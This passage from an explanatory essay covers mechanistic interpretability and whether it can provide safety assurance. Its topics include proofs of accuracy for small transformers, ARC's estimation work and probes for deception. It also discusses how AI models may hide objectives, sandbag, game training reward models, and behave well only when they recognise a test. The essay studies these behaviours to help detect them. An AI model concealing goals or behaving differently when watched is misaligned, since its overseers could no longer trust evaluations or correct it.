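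Gurnee and colleagues found that the model adds up the lengths of the tokens to keep a running count of characters. Some attention heads use this count to estimate how much room is left on the line, and later steps use the estimate to determine whether to break the line. The researchers altered these internal steps to confirm this account. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count, which they compare to visual illusions. According to Li and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues proposed this specific failure after inspecting the model's attention patterns.

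Ordinary tests of line breaking probably wouldn't include such sequences unless someone had a reason to try them. But people can predict one kind of input that causes errors without knowing how often the model will make errors in ordinary documents, or whether it has other weaknesses.

Internal differences may also help predict how well a model will cope with changes to it. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) describes language models whose middle layers favour a wrong answer that later layers correct. Ordinary further training, which rewards only right outputs, made this internal error up to 2.8 times as large while the models' answers looked perfect. When the researchers also penalised the internal error, it fell by 67–70% without lowering test accuracy. The resulting models also held up better when compressed. The original models' answers alone would have given no reason to prefer one kind of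 training to the other.

### A contest to predict robustness

Most of these researchers chose their own tasks and methods, which makes their results hard to compare. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with a common test. It uses difficult mathematics problems, many from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a competition for AI systems. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, such as rewording, new variable names, typing errors or irrelevant information. They have to predict whether the model will still answer correctly after the change.

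Mathematicians wrote each solution as a short program, so the organisers can generate many new versions of a problem and calculate the answers. In the organisers' examples, rewording one problem reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and typing errors in another reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such failures are.

The organisers tested two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. A probe of the model's activations predicted robustness correctly in 58.37% of cases (±7.5 percentage points), and a method based on signs of uncertainty while the model reasoned was correct in 69.23% (±10.13 points). The probe may have been hardly better than guessing, which would be right half the time. The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026.

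The contest's website, Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, describes the aim as telling which AI "truly understands the problem". The contest measures something narrower. A model counts as failing if it gets most of the changed versions of a problem wrong, so one that gets 40% of them wrong would still count as robust, although the organisers planned to leave out unclear cases. The hidden test was to have about 240 cases. A score of 69% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points if the cases were independent, but they come from only 30 problems, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

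Entrants can use a model's activations, but they can also use its output probabilities and other statistics that require no understanding of its mechanism. A high score therefore wouldn't show that understanding the mechanism had helped. To test whether it had, the organisers would have to compare the best entries that identify the model's method with the best entries that don't, on the same problems and types of change.

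## How complete an understanding of an AI model has to be

Researchers have predicted where models would fail on new inputs while understanding only part of what those models do. Others have studied networks small enough to understand almost completely, to see whether that understanding would let them prove how well a network performs.

### Proving a minimum accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models started training from different random starting points, and on average they were right on 99.92% of all possible lists of four numbers.

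The models all use much the same method. They take a weighted average of information about the four numbers, in which each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller, so a 13 gets about 40 times the weight of a 10. The largest number dominates the average, and the model copies it to the output.

Anyone could prove a model's accuracy without knowing this, by running it on all 16.8 million lists. That takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and becomes impossible for longer lists, since there are about 10³⁶ lists of 20 such numbers. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs. In each one, a program calculates a number b from the model's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that, for any model of this design, the accuracy is at least b. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program needs.

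One shortcut relies on the averaging. Suppose the model picks 63 from every list that ends in 12 and otherwise contains only 63s, 12s and 5s, with at least one 63, and that it also does so with 20s in place of the 5s. Then it must also pick 63 from the list 5, 20, 63, 12, which contains both 5 and 20. The program therefore has to check only lists with at most three different numbers. If it can't show that the model gets a list right, it counts that list as wrong. The table gives averages for the 151 models.

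| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the method; every list checked | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The averaging shortcut | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also the extra weight on larger numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models were equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because the shorter proofs replace more of the model with a simplified description that leaves things out. For example, a number's position in the list slightly affects its weight. When Gross and colleagues removed this effect, average accuracy hardly changed. But this result only describes the average, and for a proof they had to assume that each unexplained part takes whatever value would lower accuracy the most.

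These worst cases can be much worse than anything that could actually happen. Suppose one part of a model lowers the right answer's score by 5 points when a certain number is odd, and another part lowers it by 5 points when the same number is even. The total loss is always 5 points, but adding the worst cases for each part gives 10, because it treats the number as odd in one place and even in another. Gross and colleagues raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% largely by reducing inconsistencies of this kind. In another proof, they put only a crude limit on the error from simplifying a pathway that has almost no effect on the answers, and the guarantee dropped to 0.0003%.

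Among proofs of similar length, those for models that fitted the simplified description more closely tended to guarantee higher accuracy. Researchers can therefore use proofs to grade explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) did this for small networks that combine mathematical operations, such as two rearrangements of the same objects. Its new explanation led to proofs that were shorter and guaranteed a higher minimum accuracy than those based on earlier explanations, which suggests that the earlier explanations had missed part of the networks' method.

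### Larger models

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended this kind of proof to a type of layer that earlier studies of small arithmetic networks had left unexplained, but people still had to write a new proof for every model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to automate this using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that finds features across many layers at once. For a model that writes simple stories, the method gave useful limits on the error within single layers but not for the whole model.

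The difficulty is that errors can accumulate. If a layer can multiply an existing error by up to K, and the simplified description of that layer adds a new error of up to e, the most that can be guaranteed after the layer is

new limit = K × old limit + e

With K = 2 and e = 0.01, the limit after ten layers is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10. If the layers didn't amplify errors, and the errors were random and unrelated, the total would typically be about 0.03. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up in a real network, so a proof has to allow for the possibility that they do.

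Other researchers have worked with larger models but proved less about them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about where a transformer directs its attention, but only for inputs within a set distance of one example. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds parts of image-recognition networks that provably agree with the whole network throughout a region of similar inputs. *BlockCert* (2025) covers language models with up to about 3 billion parameters, one block of layers at a time. A computer has checked the theorem that combines the blocks, but the theorem's error limits come from measurements. The conclusion is only as reliable as the sample of inputs measured, so it depends partly on a track record.

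Small changes in wording can also undermine an explanation that seemed to fit. Ladner and Althoff (2026) point out in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers often read features from a stand-in for part of the language model, such as a sparse autoencoder, rather than from the model itself. In one example, the most active features for a sentence about growing a dangerous microbe concerned laboratory cultures. When a synonym was swapped in, the most active features concerned workplace culture instead. Someone screening requests by these features would have blocked the first version and allowed the second.

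Ladner and Althoff tested five families of language models. The worst result came from a sparse autoencoder for the small model GPT-2. In the most affected layer, only about eight or nine of the 20 most active features stayed the same when a single word was replaced, and about two did when the whole sentence was rephrased. The autoencoder was not the only cause, because GPT-2 itself changed its prediction of the next word after 21% of the single-word replacements. Retraining the autoencoder reduced the largest error they couldn't rule out by about 90%, but they could still prove only that two or three of the 20 features would stay the same after rewording. These guarantees apply to one layer at a time, since current methods can't follow a set of possible inputs through an entire large model.

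### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, hopes to avoid worst-case assumptions by estimating how often a model fails from the structure of the model. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

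10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Testers would need around 10¹⁸ random inputs to see one. Someone who understood the structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about a million inputs each, and then multiply the estimates.

All of this depends on independence, the assumption that failed when programmers wrote several versions of the same software. ARC wants to derive independence from the network's structure instead of assuming it, which takes a great deal of knowledge. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny networks, gives an idea of how much. Some of the networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 parameters, the researchers deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They think they more or less understand one with 32 parameters. For one with 432, they worked out what five of its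 16 internal units do, such as keeping track of the largest number so far, but most of the others were too densely connected to untangle. They could estimate its accuracy better by running it on random lists than by studying its structure. Llama-3-8B, the language model in many of the experiments on new inputs, has nearly 20 million times as many parameters as that network.

Progress has been faster with untrained networks, whose weights are still random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that needs much less computation than random testing. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method can sometimes estimate the probability of very rare outcomes to within 30%. For example, it could estimate a one-in-a-million probability that closely with the computation needed to test 10,000 inputs.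 But training gives a network the structure that people most want to understand, so it isn't clear how far this success will carry over to trained networks.

ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read the explanations it is looking for, which might be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. A program would use the explanation to calculate the network's failure rate, and anyone relying on the result would have to trust the program. They might have a proof that the program works, or only its record on other networks. With only the record, they would again be trusting a source beyond what has been checked.

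### Showing that something is absent

People can often show that a model has a property without understanding most of the model. For example, Gurnee and colleagues showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to decide where to break lines, and that finding holds whatever else the model contains.

Showing that a model lacks a property is much harder. Suppose investigators want to know whether a model has a *hidden objective*, a goal that it pursues but conceals. They think there is a 10% chance that it does. They examine 90% of the model, by methods that would detect the mechanism 95% of the time if it were there, and find nothing. If the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere, they had an 85.5% chance of finding it, and the probability that it exists falls to

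(0.1 × 0.145) ÷ (0.1 × 0.145 + 0.9) ≈ 1.6%

This is useful evidence, but the parts people can explain may be the simpler ones, and a hidden objective may be more likely to lie elsewhere. If half of such mechanisms would be in the unexplained tenth, the probability that the model has one falls only to about 5.5%. So the share of a model that people understand is weak evidence that it has no hidden objective, unless they also have reason to think that nothing relevant is in the rest. The proofs deal with this same problem of masking by assuming the worst about everything unexplained.

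### Whether interpretability can provide assurance

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents on AI. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, they argue that regulators ask for claims that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective, but accept evidence that can't support those claims. They say behavioural tests are often adequate for showing that a model has some ability or for putting a limit on its bias. But a model that conceals an objective whenever someone tests it produces the same results as a model with no hidden objective, so more tests of the same kind can't distinguish the two.

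They conclude that evidence from inside models is necessary, though methods for getting it are not yet good enough to be sufficient on their own. They propose adding three types of internal evidence to the tests that outside evaluators already run on some models before release: probes, experiments that swap activations between inputs, and comparisons of a model before and after training. They cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. How useful such probes are depends on how common deception is. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses will include 100 deceptive ones and produce about 10,000 false alarms, so around 99% of the alarms will be false. Probes also often do worse on types of deception unlike their training examples, as Yoo and Skapars found with sandbagging.

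Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, no longer thinks that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) explains why he changed his mind. Nanda thinks people apply a double standard when they conclude from the flaws in behavioural tests that they must look inside the model, because interpretability has serious flaws too. Internal processes seem harder for a model to fake than answers, but models pack many concepts into the same neurons, and the tools for separating them make errors. Seth and Sankarapu's argument about identical test results also applies to internal evidence. If a deceptive mechanism is in a part of the model that nobody can interpret, investigators will see the same thing as in an honest model.

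In the discussion below *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one commenter suggests that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a new system from that part alone and leave out whatever might be hiding in the remaining 0.1%. Another replies that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they are meant to explain. Many pieces that make sense individually might also do something unexpected in combination. The suggestion is still good in principle, because the new system wouldn't contain the unexplained part, so people wouldn't have to make claims about it. They would need to show that the new system worked well enough to be worth using.

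Nanda still wants to use interpretability, combined with other imperfect checks, such as reading a model's written reasoning, asking many copies of the model the same question and looking for inconsistencies, or testing it in situations set up to look as if it could misbehave unobserved. On this view, internal evidence is useful mainly because it may fail in different cases from behavioural tests, even if it fails just as often. He is pessimistic mainly about guaranteeing the safety of systems far more intelligent than people, and he allows that a breakthrough, perhaps by AI researchers, could prove him wrong.

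Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more optimistic in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compares relying on a model's behaviour to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He hopes for something like a medical scan, with a high chance of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He was willing to bet strongly that researchers would achieve this within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. As evidence, he cited recent progress by researchers, who had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and had begun to trace how features combine, for instance when a model gets from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". But he estimated that even a small model may contain at least a billion concepts, so 30 million would be about 3% of them at most.

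The two positions differ mainly on how reliable a scan for problems in a model could become, and how soon. A scan that finds most problems would not prove that a model has none, and Amodei says he would use it alongside other methods.

Since then, some researchers have moved away from seeking complete understanding, while others have argued for it. In December 2025, Nanda wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely and would work on tasks that let them measure whether a method helps. ARC published AlgZoo the following month, partly as a challenge to researchers who still hope for complete understanding. ARC argues that these researchers have spent too much effort on understanding parts of huge models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Barez and colleagues treat the two approaches as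 having different trade-offs, and list false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks.

### Searching for a planted objective

Nobody can directly measure how well a scan finds hidden objectives in real models without knowing which models have them. But researchers can plant an objective in a model and see whether other people find it. Anthropic did this in 2025. One group trained a language model to exploit errors in the automatic systems that score answers during training, and to hide this. Four teams who didn't know how the model had been trained then investigated it.

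Three of the teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively, and Seth and Sankarapu cite the result in support of examining internals.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed. The fourth team lacked both the training data and the internals, and data used to plant an objective are likely to contain clues about it. Because only one team worked without either, luck or skill might also explain part of the difference. Separating these explanations would require several teams with the internals alone, several with the data alone, and several with neither.

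These auditing games would also need to include some models with nothing wrong. All four teams investigated a model with a planted problem, so the experiment tested whether they could find a problem that was there, but not whether a team that found nothing would have been right to call a model safe. Even a good record in such games might not carry over to objectives that arise by accident in ordinary training, which may look quite different inside the model from planted ones.

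### When models recognise tests

A record of good behaviour is much weaker evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses models that misbehave only when some internal condition holds, such as the model having concluded that nobody is watching. The condition is rare in tests and common in use. Suppose it holds in one test in a million and in half of real uses, and the model always misbehaves when it holds. After 100,000 tests, there is still about a 90% chance that the testers have seen no misbehaviour. If the model was equally likely, before testing, to be of this kind or safe, Srivastava's formula implies that any estimate of its failure rate in use based on those tests will be wrong by at least 11 percentage points on average.

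More tests would eventually help in that case, but not if the model judges just once whether it is being tested and behaves accordingly throughout, as Kaur notes it might. Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test. A clean result on 1,000 independent cases would then be about 23,000 times as likely from a safe model as from this one. But if there is an 80% chance that the unsafe model recognises the set of tests and behaves perfectly, a clean result is only 1.25 times as likely from the safe model.

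Companies have begun to address this problem with evidence from models' internals in their *system cards*, the reports they publish on a model's abilities and safety. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked for internal patterns associated with recognising a test, weakened them while the model was running, and repeated some of the safety tests. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, which suggests that the model's good record had depended partly on its recognising the tests. Nanda cites this work as an example of a simple method working better than more complex ones.

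This is a sensible use of partial understanding, because the researchers only needed to find one thing that made the model's record misleading and see what happened without it. They didn't need to know how the model worked in general. As usual, though, it is hard to show that a problem is absent. If misbehaviour had not increased, the model might have been safe, or the researchers might have weakened the wrong patterns and left it able to recognise tests in some other way. An increase can also be ambiguous, because changing a model's activations may disturb more than the intended pattern.

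Srivastava also calculates how much a probe for the internal condition would help. If the probe is right 90% of the time both when the condition holds and when it doesn't, about 62,000 inputs are enough to estimate the risk to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. But the inputs have to come from real use, and somebody has to know which condition to look for. People who could reliably judge the model's behaviour on such inputs would need far fewer of them and no probe. The probe is more useful when bad behaviour is hard to recognise from the outside, as it may be with deception.

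### Warnings, bounded claims and guarantees

Knowing one relevant fact about an AI model's internals can justify a warning against trusting it. Suppose a company wants a model to approve changes to its software without human review. If researchers find that the model's approvals depend on whether a change comes with a confident explanation, the company has a reason to keep its human reviewers, even if the model has a perfect record and nobody understands the rest of the model.

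A warning can also make testing much more efficient. Kaur calculates that a test that flags a bad model 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time is worth about 4,400 ordinary prompts, if those prompts reveal harm at a rate of one in 1,000 for the bad model and one in 2,000 for the good one. In this case the testers could write faulty changes with confident explanations and see whether the model approves them, which they might never have tried without the warning.

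For a *bounded claim*, the company needs to know how the model does a particular task and over what range of inputs the explanation holds. For example, it might find that the model checks for a certain kind of error the same way in two programming languages, and rely on the model for that check in both. Some bounded claims have proofs, such as those about inputs close to a single example. Most are based on experiments, so the company should expect exceptions and keep checking a sample of the approvals. It couldn't rule out other ways the model might let a bad change through.

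A *guarantee* covers every input in a stated range, and whoever gives it has to account for the whole model, either by explaining each part or by showing that the unexplained parts can't do enough harm to matter. Researchers have given guarantees for networks that find the largest of four numbers. They had an exact definition of a right answer, which the company doesn't have for a good software change. ARC suggests that another AI system could judge whether an output is catastrophic, but acknowledges that a cleverer model might learn to fool the judge. In that case, even a correct proof that the judge would almost never call an output catastrophic might not show that the model was safe.
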